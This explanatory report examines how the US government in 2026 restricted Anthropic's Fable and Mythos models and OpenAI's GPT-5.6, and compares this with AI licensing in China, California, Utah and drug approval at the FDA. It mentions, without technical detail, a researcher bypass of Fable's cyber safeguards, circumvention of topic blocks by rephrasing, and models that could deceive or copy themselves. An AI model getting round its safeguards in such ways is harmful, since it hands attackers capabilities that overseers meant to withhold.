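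Anthropic also disputed that the bypass was dangerous. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government hasn't published the assessment behind its order. A senior official blamed the company's conduct, telling Fox Business that its response to the concerns had destroyed trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

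Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter that Lutnick sent on June 26. The letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos again to the organizations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable stayed offline. Mythos had fewer safeguards but came back first, presumably because officials could approve its users one by one.

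On June 30 Lutnick dropped the license requirement for both models, and Fable returned on July 1. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The arrangement therefore resembled a conditional license, although Anthropic no longer needed a license. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it blocked harmless coding requests more often too.

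It's less clear what happened to Mythos. S&P Global (2026) called the government's reversal partial, but Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the June 30 letter as ending the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic reported the same. The accounts probably differ because Mythos had never been on general sale. When the controls ended, only the US organizations approved on June 26 had regained access, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners, including foreign ones. On July 1, Anthropic said that access to both models was restored, but didn't specify whether this included every earlier partner. The legal restriction on Mythos probably ended on June 30, while officials kept an informal say in who could use it.

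### OpenAI's limited preview

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for about 20 companies instead of the general public. OpenAI said it had shown the model to officials beforehand and limited the launch at their request. It didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

OpenAI said it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* reported that officials had approved each name, and *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) also reported that customers needed government clearance. Sharing a list lets officials object, whereas an approval system makes each customer wait for access until officials act. Records that the government later described in court support the reports that approval was required. They include emails,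 the earliest dated June 25, telling AI labs which partners had clearance for early access to a covered model.

The preview lasted 13 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on July 9. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) cites an Axios report that the White House cleared the wider launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI executives. The Next Web credited the Commerce Department with the clearance, while Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6* credited Commerce in coordination with the White House. None of these accounts identifies the official who made the decision or the standard that the model had met.

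### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but didn't publish it. A White House official told reporters the document was unclassified but saw no need to share it with everyone. On August 4, officials went through it with invited companies.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers closed models, whose weights stay with the developer, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it. Various officials would take part in the review, so no single agency would be in charge.

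Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. The tests would cover roughly what customers would get, but could come long after companies began using the models internally. The exclusion of open models is stranger, because nobody can recall one after its release. The administration was considering adding them, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

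Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the first response, which was 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found in response to a narrower request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the government's index of them. One is the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated July 31. Another 28 are messages to AI labs about trusted partners, the last from September 17, so officials were still clearing partners well after the GPT-5.6 launch. The remaining record is a draft executive order from May, which the government cited as the document on the framework's legal authority.

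The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified national security information, although the White House official had called it unclassified in August. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The framework was still unpublished in early November.

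### Why treating access as an export was new

Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. US export controls mostly work through published rules about products, buyers and destinations. BIS has used is-informed letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. A chipmaker that receives such a letter can usually hold back the restricted customer's order and keep selling to everyone else.

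Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. But his letter covered foreign nationals from every country, so Canadians lost access too. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, found no precedent for such a broad restriction on these grounds, but they thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for its fear of foreign military intelligence.

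It's also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. When the programmer in Toronto asks Fable a question, the model stays on its server and only the answer reaches Canada. Export rules count some disclosures inside the United States as exports to the recipient's home country, but only disclosures of technology or source code, and a Fable user sees neither the weights nor the code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had not treated remote use of cloud software as an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that BIS didn't already have that power.

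The government could reply that users can extract the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese labs of this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs. An engineer can do this with a lot of work, yet the rules on disclosure to foreigners in the United States explicitly exclude object code. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation shouldn't turn every chat into an export. This is a strong argument about the existing rules, though a lab with thousands of accounts might copy a model's abilities much faster than an engineer could reconstruct a large program.

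Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. If so, BIS could use the same legal theory again before any judge has ruled on it.

### What a licensing law would have supplied

The US government's actions in 2026 had few of the features of a normal licensing law. Such a law normally sets out what it covers, what standard applicants have to meet and how long officials can take to decide. It also requires officials to give reasons for a refusal, lets applicants appeal and creates a record that others can check.

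| | Anthropic's models | GPT-5.6 | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of what is covered | Two models, by name | None published | Reported terms, with no clear definitions |
| Published standard | None | None | None, and the hacking test is classified |
| Deadline for officials | None known | None known | Review of up to 30 days |
| Reasons | A type of risk, without details | None published | Unknown |
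| Appeal | To Commerce itself, or a difficult lawsuit | No formal order to appeal | Unknown |
| Public record | Letters obtained by the press | Company statements and press reports | All requested records withheld |

Anthropic could have applied for an export license, but BIS handles those applications and is part of the Commerce Department, which had just imposed the requirement. Going to court would also have been difficult. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies, so a company would mainly have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the act or violated the Constitution. OpenAI had even weaker grounds for an appeal because it had agreed to a request.

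Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the June 12 letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one, S&P Global reported. By contrast, when a company applies for an export license, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. Commerce could therefore impose the requirement on Anthropic with less review than it would need to grant a license.

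Kessler also said that BIS doesn't assess the models, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office elsewhere in Commerce. So the work of a licensing officer was split. CAISI tested the models, BIS handled export controls, and the secretary signed the letters. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the center, since renamed, was recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

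Suppose the developer of Larch used the August framework. The threshold for coverage is classified, so the developer would have to ask whether Larch was covered. If it was, the developer could hand over the model for 30 days. Suppose that on the last day, officials said they were still worried about a possible bypass and wanted another three weeks. Under the executive order, the developer could refuse and launch Larch anyway. But its lawyers would know that Commerce moved against Fable only three days after its release, and they would probably advise waiting.

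### The dispute over de facto licensing

By the end of June, Lee (2026) was already describing the result as licensing in practice in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. Anthropic's case was literally licensing if Commerce had the authority it claimed, because the company needed a license to give foreigners access. OpenAI had agreed to a request over GPT-5.6, so whether its case counts as licensing depends on whether it could realistically have refused. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the pathway in the executive order. A review backed by that threat is voluntary only formally, so "licensing" seems a fair description of the events of June and July.

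It's harder to say whether the August framework is de facto licensing. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also called it that, but noted that the public still didn't know which models it covered or who had access to the document. The framework isn't a license if companies can decline a review without consequences, and no outsider can check whether they can while the terms are secret.

Critics from both parties objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said on X that the country can't regulate its most important technology with "secret, voluntary rules", Fortune (2026) reported. More than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but he saw none for hiding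 how the program works. That distinction seems right, because a developer could train a model to pass a published test, or an attacker could learn from it, but neither gains much from knowing who makes the decision and how long it takes. The government argues that its lists of trusted partners come from confidential customer data, which justifies withholding the names but not the rules for choosing them.

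The secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress, a liberal policy group, warned in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a president could give one political party early access before an election, or hold back a model that competed with a company in which his family had invested. Those cases are hypothetical, but the center could also point to a real conflict between the Defense Department and Anthropic, which had been in court since February over the department's attempt to designate the company a supply chain risk. That dispute made it easier to suspect that the June 12 letter was a punishment.

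Two weeks later, the government also restricted OpenAI, which had no such dispute, and this is evidence against that suspicion. The government did treat Anthropic more harshly, giving it an order with 90 minutes to comply, while OpenAI received a request. But Fable was already in public use and GPT-5.6 wasn't, which could explain the difference. The government hasn't released an official record comparing the two models' risks, which would help settle the matter.

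The other main complaint is that Congress never authorized the system. Protect Democracy argued that lawmakers can't oversee a program whose terms they haven't seen, and that excluded companies can't find out why they were excluded. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government now makes major policy through private letters to individual companies rather than through rules that apply to all.

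The case for the government's action starts with what these models can do. Anthropic describes Mythos as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Because Fable runs on the same model, anyone with an account could have gained those abilities if its safeguards were completely bypassed. On June 12 officials knew of a partial bypass and may not have known how much further it went. They also had few other ways to act quickly. Just Security suggested that without broader AI safety rules, Commerce might have no option except private, one-off directives. Even the Center for American Progress accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

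This is a better reason for a short emergency stop than for more than two weeks without a public explanation. The stop also took the models away from people defending computer systems. By June 14, more than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals had signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

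In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. But it objected to the apparent standard that one narrow bypass was enough for a recall. No developer can yet make a model completely resistant to bypasses, so that standard would essentially stop new frontier releases.

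A workable standard would have to separate minor bypasses from serious ones. Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass on four points: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first point because weaker models could do the same things. A widely shared prompt that let a beginner break into many hospital networks would score high on all four. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so the companies that would have to meet the standard are also writing it. A licensing officer could use their draft, but would need enough expertise to rescore a bypass when the developer called it minor.

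## AI licenses already in force in China, California and Utah

China, California and Utah already require official permission for some uses of AI, and they publish far more of their rules than the Trump administration did in 2026. China examines chatbots before they are released to the public. California issues permits for driverless cars. Utah lets a few companies use AI to renew or write prescriptions.

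### China's filing system for chatbots

China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require a filing from any service with "public opinion attributes" or the ability to mobilize people, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). In practice, that covers almost any public chatbot. A company doesn't have to file to use a model internally, even if it plans to release it later.

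The provider applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. The provincial office examines the application, and the national office reviews it. The process takes three to six months, according to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions. The examiners receive the provider's own safety assessment, its keyword filter, its test questions and its rules for labeling training data. A company that builds an app on a model that has already passed needs only a simpler registration with the provincial office, which takes two to three months.

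China's filing requirement for chatbots works as a license, though it isn't officially one, because a company can't lawfully open its service until an official accepts its application. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes an earlier rule, from 2022, that gave providers of recommendation algorithms ten working days after launch to file, which suggests simple registration. The CAC can take down a chatbot service that hasn't filed, and app stores have to check compliance before listing an app, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

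MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported that the CAC approved 446 services in 2025, nearly two per working day, bringing the total to 748. The CAC approved another 48 in January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert counted 72 more in March and April, for a total of 868. The published lists include only approved services, so they don't show how many applications the CAC rejected.

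A standards committee, not the CAC, wrote the test. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) set out what a provider has to check, and the committee later turned it into a national standard. The provider runs the tests itself or hires a firm to do it. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 named risks, another 500 questions that the model should refuse, and 500 harmless ones that it should answer. The main pass marks apply to random samples:

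| What the provider checks | Sample size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the 31 risks | At least 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Harmless questions | At least 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

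A model could therefore give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. Ordinary users would probably see a much lower rate, because the questions target known risks. A bigger weakness than the pass mark is that the company writes its own questions and could make them easy. An examiner who suspected this would need to test the model with new questions.

Without the limit on refusals, a company could pass by making its model refuse anything sensitive. The harmless questions include some about China's political system and history, so a model that declines to discuss Chinese history at all would fail. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that the document gives specific guidelines on these subjects.

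Most of the 31 risks concern what the model writes. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", including violence, obscenity and incitement to subvert the state. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest include commercial misconduct, violations of privacy and other personal rights, and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine. Regulators in any country would worry about some of these risks, but others are on the list because China censors political speech.

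The 2024 document gives far less space to the dangers that the American proposals focus on. ETO AGORA's English text tells providers to pay "close attention" to long-term risks. It mentions models that could deceive people or copy themselves, and misuse for malware or biological and chemical weapons, but sets no test or pass mark for any of them. A developer could meet every numerical requirement in the table without finding out whether its model can plan a cyberattack.

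### California's permits for driverless cars

Two California agencies license driverless taxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and on which ones. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them.

A company first gets a California DMV permit to test with a human driver in the seat, then one to test without a driver, and finally one to deploy its cars commercially. Mishra (2026) reported for Reuters that rules issued in April 2026 require 50,000 test miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. According to the DMV, an applicant for deployment has to certify that it drove its test miles throughout the "operational design domain". This means the roads, speeds and conditions in which the car will operate. A company that tested only in sunny suburbs couldn't use those miles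 to get a permit for foggy freeways.

Few companies in California have progressed from testing self-driving vehicles to deploying them. According to an analysis for the State Assembly, 36 companies had permits to test with a driver, six had permits to test without one, and only Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had a deployment permit.

The two agencies can take very different amounts of time. In January 2026, Waymo asked the utilities commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan so that it could carry passengers in more of the state and in a new type of vehicle. The DMV had approved the expansion, but the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) did not approve the plan until August 14, more than six months after the request. An AI developer might update its model several times in that period.

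Test operators have long had to report any collision that causes injury or damage within ten days. The April rules added broader data reporting and standards for the remote staff who assist the cars. They also let officials order driverless cars to leave or stay out of a temporary zone around an emergency. A company whose cars violate such an order risks having its permit restricted or suspended, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

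The DMV first used its suspension power on a large scale against Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for driverless testing.

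The DMV's main reasons were that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise staff had shown officials video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play the whole video but a bad internet connection had interfered, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud.

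The utilities commission later fined Cruise $112,500 for withholding information, a trivial sum for General Motors. Losing its permits did Cruise far more harm, because it couldn't run its business without them. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

The DMV imposed a narrower restriction on Waymo in November 2026. Waymo had begun driverless freeway rides in California a year earlier. The company paused them in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June to fix the problem, and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Then three Waymo taxis entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

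On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's attempted fixes. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. Waymo also suspended its freeway service in other states, where the DMV has no authority.

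Waymo's cars are still driving on California's surface streets. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the company's crash rate per million miles is falling, even though accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as it put more of them on the road. The DMV was right not to rely on that average, because a car can be safer than a human driver overall and still be dangerous to a road crew working in a closed lane.

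Waymo lost permission to drive on one type of road, while Cruise lost permission to run driverless cars at all. The injury in the Cruise case was much worse, but trust probably also played a part, because a partial ban works only if the regulator believes the company's account of what its cars can do elsewhere.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has no license for an AI doctor, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can agree to waive a rule for one company for up to 12 months, with possible extensions. The agency that normally enforces the rule must also sign the agreement. For prescriptions, this is the Division of Professional Licensing, which promises not to take action against the company as long as the company keeps to the agreement.

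The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that a participant has no license or property right, and that the state may end an agreement at any time and for any reason. But the AI's prescriptions would normally be unlawful without the agreement, so the agreement works like a license that is unusually easy to revoke.

The first participant was Doctronic, a telehealth company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had already signed in October 2025, set out three phases of physician review. Physicians would approve every renewal for the first 250 patients, review renewals for the next 1,000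 patients after they were issued, and then check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

The agreement covered about 190 drugs, so the first phase would have averaged little more than one patient per drug. The office later changed this condition, and each group of medications now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can leave the first phase. It also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms.

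The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, learned about the pilot only after it had started. In April 2026 the board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, arguing that every refill requires a clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions. The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch.

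That was a reasonable answer to the demand for suspension, but it didn't explain why officials had left out the state's medical board. A working group of board members now reviews proposals alongside outside clinicians, and companies usually go through several rounds of revisions.

In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents about three months into the pilot. Outside testers who attacked the system had found possible vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Doctronic was still in the pilot's first phase. In slides for the board, the State of Utah added that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

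In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI system write new prescriptions. Nolla Health's app treats mild to moderate acne in adults, using photographs of the patient's face and a medical questionnaire. It can choose from eight topical medicines, including creams and gels. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told KPCW that acne was very common and comparatively low in risk (*Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). Under rules that officials call "hard stops", the app must refuse or hand over certain cases, including severe acne and patients who are pregnant.

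Two Utah-licensed physicians must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 400 patients, the AI sends prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them afterward in weekly batches. After that, physicians check at least 10 percent of prescriptions once a month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). A physician chosen by the medical board oversees the reviews.

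To advance, Nolla must reach 100 patients, and its AI must agree with the physicians at least 95 percent of the time and miss no hard stops. Nolla must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription beforehand. The office also has outside firms examine decision logs and test the safeguards, so it doesn't depend entirely on Nolla's monthly reports.

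John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that an AI practicing on its own should have to meet the same high standards as a human, and that he doubted it could. Nolla reports agreement with doctors in more than 96 percent of cases in its own tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. That is just above the state's pass mark.

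### How much 100 or 500 clean cases can prove

Suppose the physicians find no mistakes in the first 100 acne prescriptions. The AI might still make occasional mistakes that, by chance, did not occur in those cases. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 100 cases and an error rate of 3 percent, this is 0.97^100, or about 5 percent. An official who sees no errors in 100 cases can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3 percent.

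The same calculation gives a limit of roughly 3/*n* for any large number of cases *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Clean cases in a row | Upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence | Where Utah uses this number |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Acne pilot, first stage |
| 250 | 1.2% | Doctronic, each group of drugs in the first phase |
| 500 | 0.6% | Acne pilot, first two stages |
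| 30,000 | 0.01% | Nowhere |

These limits assume a perfect record, which Utah doesn't require. At 95 percent agreement, physicians could disagree with the acne AI in five of the first 100 cases, and the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 10 percent. A physician would need to review each disagreement to find out whether the AI made an error, since doctors also disagree with one another. Utah set a stricter standard for a pilot that renews psychiatric drugs. That AI has to agree with physicians more than 98 percent of the time over 250 requests and more than 99 percent over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

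The rule on hard stops is less strict than it sounds. If only ten of the first 500 patients have a condition that should trigger one, and the AI catches all ten, the result rests on ten cases, not 500. An AI that misses a quarter of such patients would still have a better than 5 percent chance of catching all ten. Officials could estimate the miss rate much better by testing the app on hundreds of invented patients who should trigger a hard stop.

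Rare harms are harder still to find. If one prescription in 10,000 causes a serious injury, there is about a 5 percent chance that any of the first 500 patients will be injured. The monthly checks would miss nine out of ten such cases, because they sample only 10 percent of prescriptions. Officials would have to rely on patients and doctors to notice the injury, connect it to the prescription and report it. Drug trials can also miss rare harms, so regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approval.

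This is tolerable for acne cream, because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. It would be a poor basis for letting an AI renew flecainide unsupervised, because a wrong decision about a heart-rhythm drug can kill. Utah's office says it requires more evidence as the risk rises, and dropping flecainide fits that policy.

California's 50,000-mile requirement has the same problem. Traffic in the United States kills a little over one person per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless car does at least as well, a company would need roughly 250 million miles without a death. Testing for 50,000 miles can reveal frequent mistakes, but it provides almost no evidence about fatal crashes. The DMV therefore has to learn about fatal crashes from cars that are already carrying passengers.

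The formula also assumes that cases are independent, which often isn't true of software. Three Waymo taxis entered the same closed construction area, presumably because they were running the same program and misread the same scene. Three human drivers would have been less likely to all make the same mistake. An AI that misjudges acne on one skin tone could do well for months, then fail repeatedly when more patients with that skin tone sign up. After a major software update, the earlier clean cases are evidence about a system the company no longer uses.

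An attacker trying to trick a prescribing system will keep trying until something works, so the failure rate among ordinary patients is a poor guide to how easily an attacker could succeed.

### Why a general-purpose model is harder to license

The acne app is limited to short lists of drugs and permitted patients. California's permit likewise specifies where a car may drive, so when Waymo's cars failed on freeways, the DMV could remove freeways from the permit and leave the rest in place. Such limits make the licensing officer's job manageable, because both the testing and the penalty can fit the task.

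A general-purpose model has no such list. Larch's customers might ask it about acne, tax law and viruses, and good results on one subject are weak evidence about another. A regulator could order the developer to block a dangerous subject, but that would be less reliable than keeping Waymo's cars off the freeway, because users can get around the block by rephrasing a question, as the researchers did with Fable's safeguards.

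Officials in Utah and California can also count failures. In Utah, a physician can compare a prescription with the one they would have written, and in California, a crash leaves damage that somebody reports. China does license general-purpose chatbots, partly by counting unacceptable answers to a prepared list of questions. This works for insults or banned political statements, where one bad answer usually does limited harm. Counting failures doesn't work for help with a biological weapon, because a regulator can't wait for attacks to calculate a rate, and an attacker is unlikely to report that the model was useful. A licensing officer would need evidence of what the model can do before anyone misuses it, and some continuing check on how people use it after release.

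A regulator knows whom to contact at a large AI company, as it does with Waymo and Nolla. Unless the developer has published the weights, it can restrict the model for every customer at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026. But Waymo decides how its cars drive, so it knows much more about what its product is doing than an AI company, whose customers decide what to use the model for.

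## Drug approval as a model for AI licensing

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to collect evidence about a new drug before selling it, and refuses approval if the evidence is poor. People who want AI to be licensed often cite the FDA as their model. In May 2026 White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that AI models should reach the public only after proof of safety, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). In October Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed an FDA-style approval system, as Shibu reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026). Hinton said that convincing the FDA costs around a billion dollars and thought AI companies should face a requirement at least as demanding, according to the Chinese news site IT之家, in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*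 (2026).

Some AI executives prefer alternatives to the drug-approval model. Dario Amodei wants the government to be able to block unsafe AI systems, but he would base the regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a body like Finra, the industry-funded organization that polices Wall Street under government oversight (TechCentral, *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*).

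### How the FDA reviews a drug

Congress gave the FDA its powers gradually, often after disasters. Under a 1906 law, officials could act only against drugs already on sale. In 1937 a medicine made with a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA kept thalidomide off the US market, but after the drug caused severe birth defects in other countries, Congress in 1962 also required companies to prove that a new drug works.

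A company first studies a drug in the laboratory and in animals. Before giving it to people, the company must send the FDA its results and its plan for the first trial. The FDA has 30 days to object, and an ethics board must also approve the trial. The company then normally tests the drug in three phases. The typical figures below come from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study of how FDA methods might apply to AI.

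| Phase | Participants | Length | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 100 | Several months | Is the drug safe, and at what dose? |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Up to two years | Does it seem to work, and what are the side effects? |
| 3 | Up to 3,000 patients | One to four years | Do the benefits hold up, and do other harms appear? |

The company and the FDA agree in advance on an endpoint, the result that will show whether the drug works. For a migraine drug, this might be the share of patients without pain two hours after a dose. For some diseases the FDA accepts a faster substitute, such as a shrinking tumor instead of longer survival.

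The drug company pays for the trials and runs them, often through contractors, then submits the results in an application that can fill tens of thousands of pages. The FDA assigns a team to review it. A physician examines the benefits and side effects, and a statistician checks the analysis. A toxicologist reviews the animal studies, a clinical pharmacologist checks the dose, and chemists study how the company makes the drug. Inspectors may visit the factory and the clinics that ran the trials. For difficult cases the FDA can ask a committee of outside experts to vote, but it doesn't have to follow their advice.

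Suppose a statistician is reviewing a migraine drug. The company reports that 30 percent of patients on the drug were free of pain, against 20 percent on a placebo. The statistician has the data for each patient and sees that the company left out everyone who quit the trial. Of 1,000 patients on the drug, 120 quit, and 264 of the remaining 880 were free of pain. Of 1,000 on the placebo, 40 quit, and 192 of the remaining 960 were free of pain. If the statistician counts everyone who quit as a treatment failure, the rates are 26.4 and 19.2 percent, so the drug's advantage falls from 10 percentage points to about 7.

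The physician then reads the records of the 120 who quit and finds two with high liver enzymes and high bilirubin, a combination that doctors recognize as a warning of severe liver injury. That risk might be acceptable in a cancer drug, but probably not in a migraine drug when safer ones exist. The physician could ask for another trial, recommend a warning on the label or recommend refusal. A senior official makes the decision after reading all the reviews.

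The law gives the FDA 180 days to act on an application, but the agency and the industry have agreed on longer targets. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA has a 60-day period to check that the application is complete, then aims to decide within ten months, or six for a priority drug. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug is not automatically approved. If the FDA refuses, it sends the company a letter listing the problems, and the company can fix them and apply again.

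After approval, the company must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days, the same limit that SB 53 sets for most critical safety incidents at AI companies. The FDA can inspect factories, require new warnings, order further studies and withdraw the drug, but it loses much of its leverage once the drug is on sale. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

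### Staff, fees and refusals

The FDA had about 18,000 employees in 2022, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, though many of them work on food, medical devices or tobacco. Its drug center had roughly 6,000 before the cuts of 2025 and approved 50 new drugs in 2024. Those employees also handle trial plans, generic drugs, factory inspections and thousands of drugs already on sale, so the ratio of 120 employees per new drug doesn't measure how many people each approval takes.

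AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) gives the FDA's 2024 budget as $7.2 billion, $500 million more than in 2023. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives a conflicting figure of about $8 billion for 2023, which may come from a budget request. Company fees cover about half of the FDA's budget and about two thirds of the cost of its human drug program. In the 2026 fiscal year, the fee for a drug application with clinical data was about $4.7 million.

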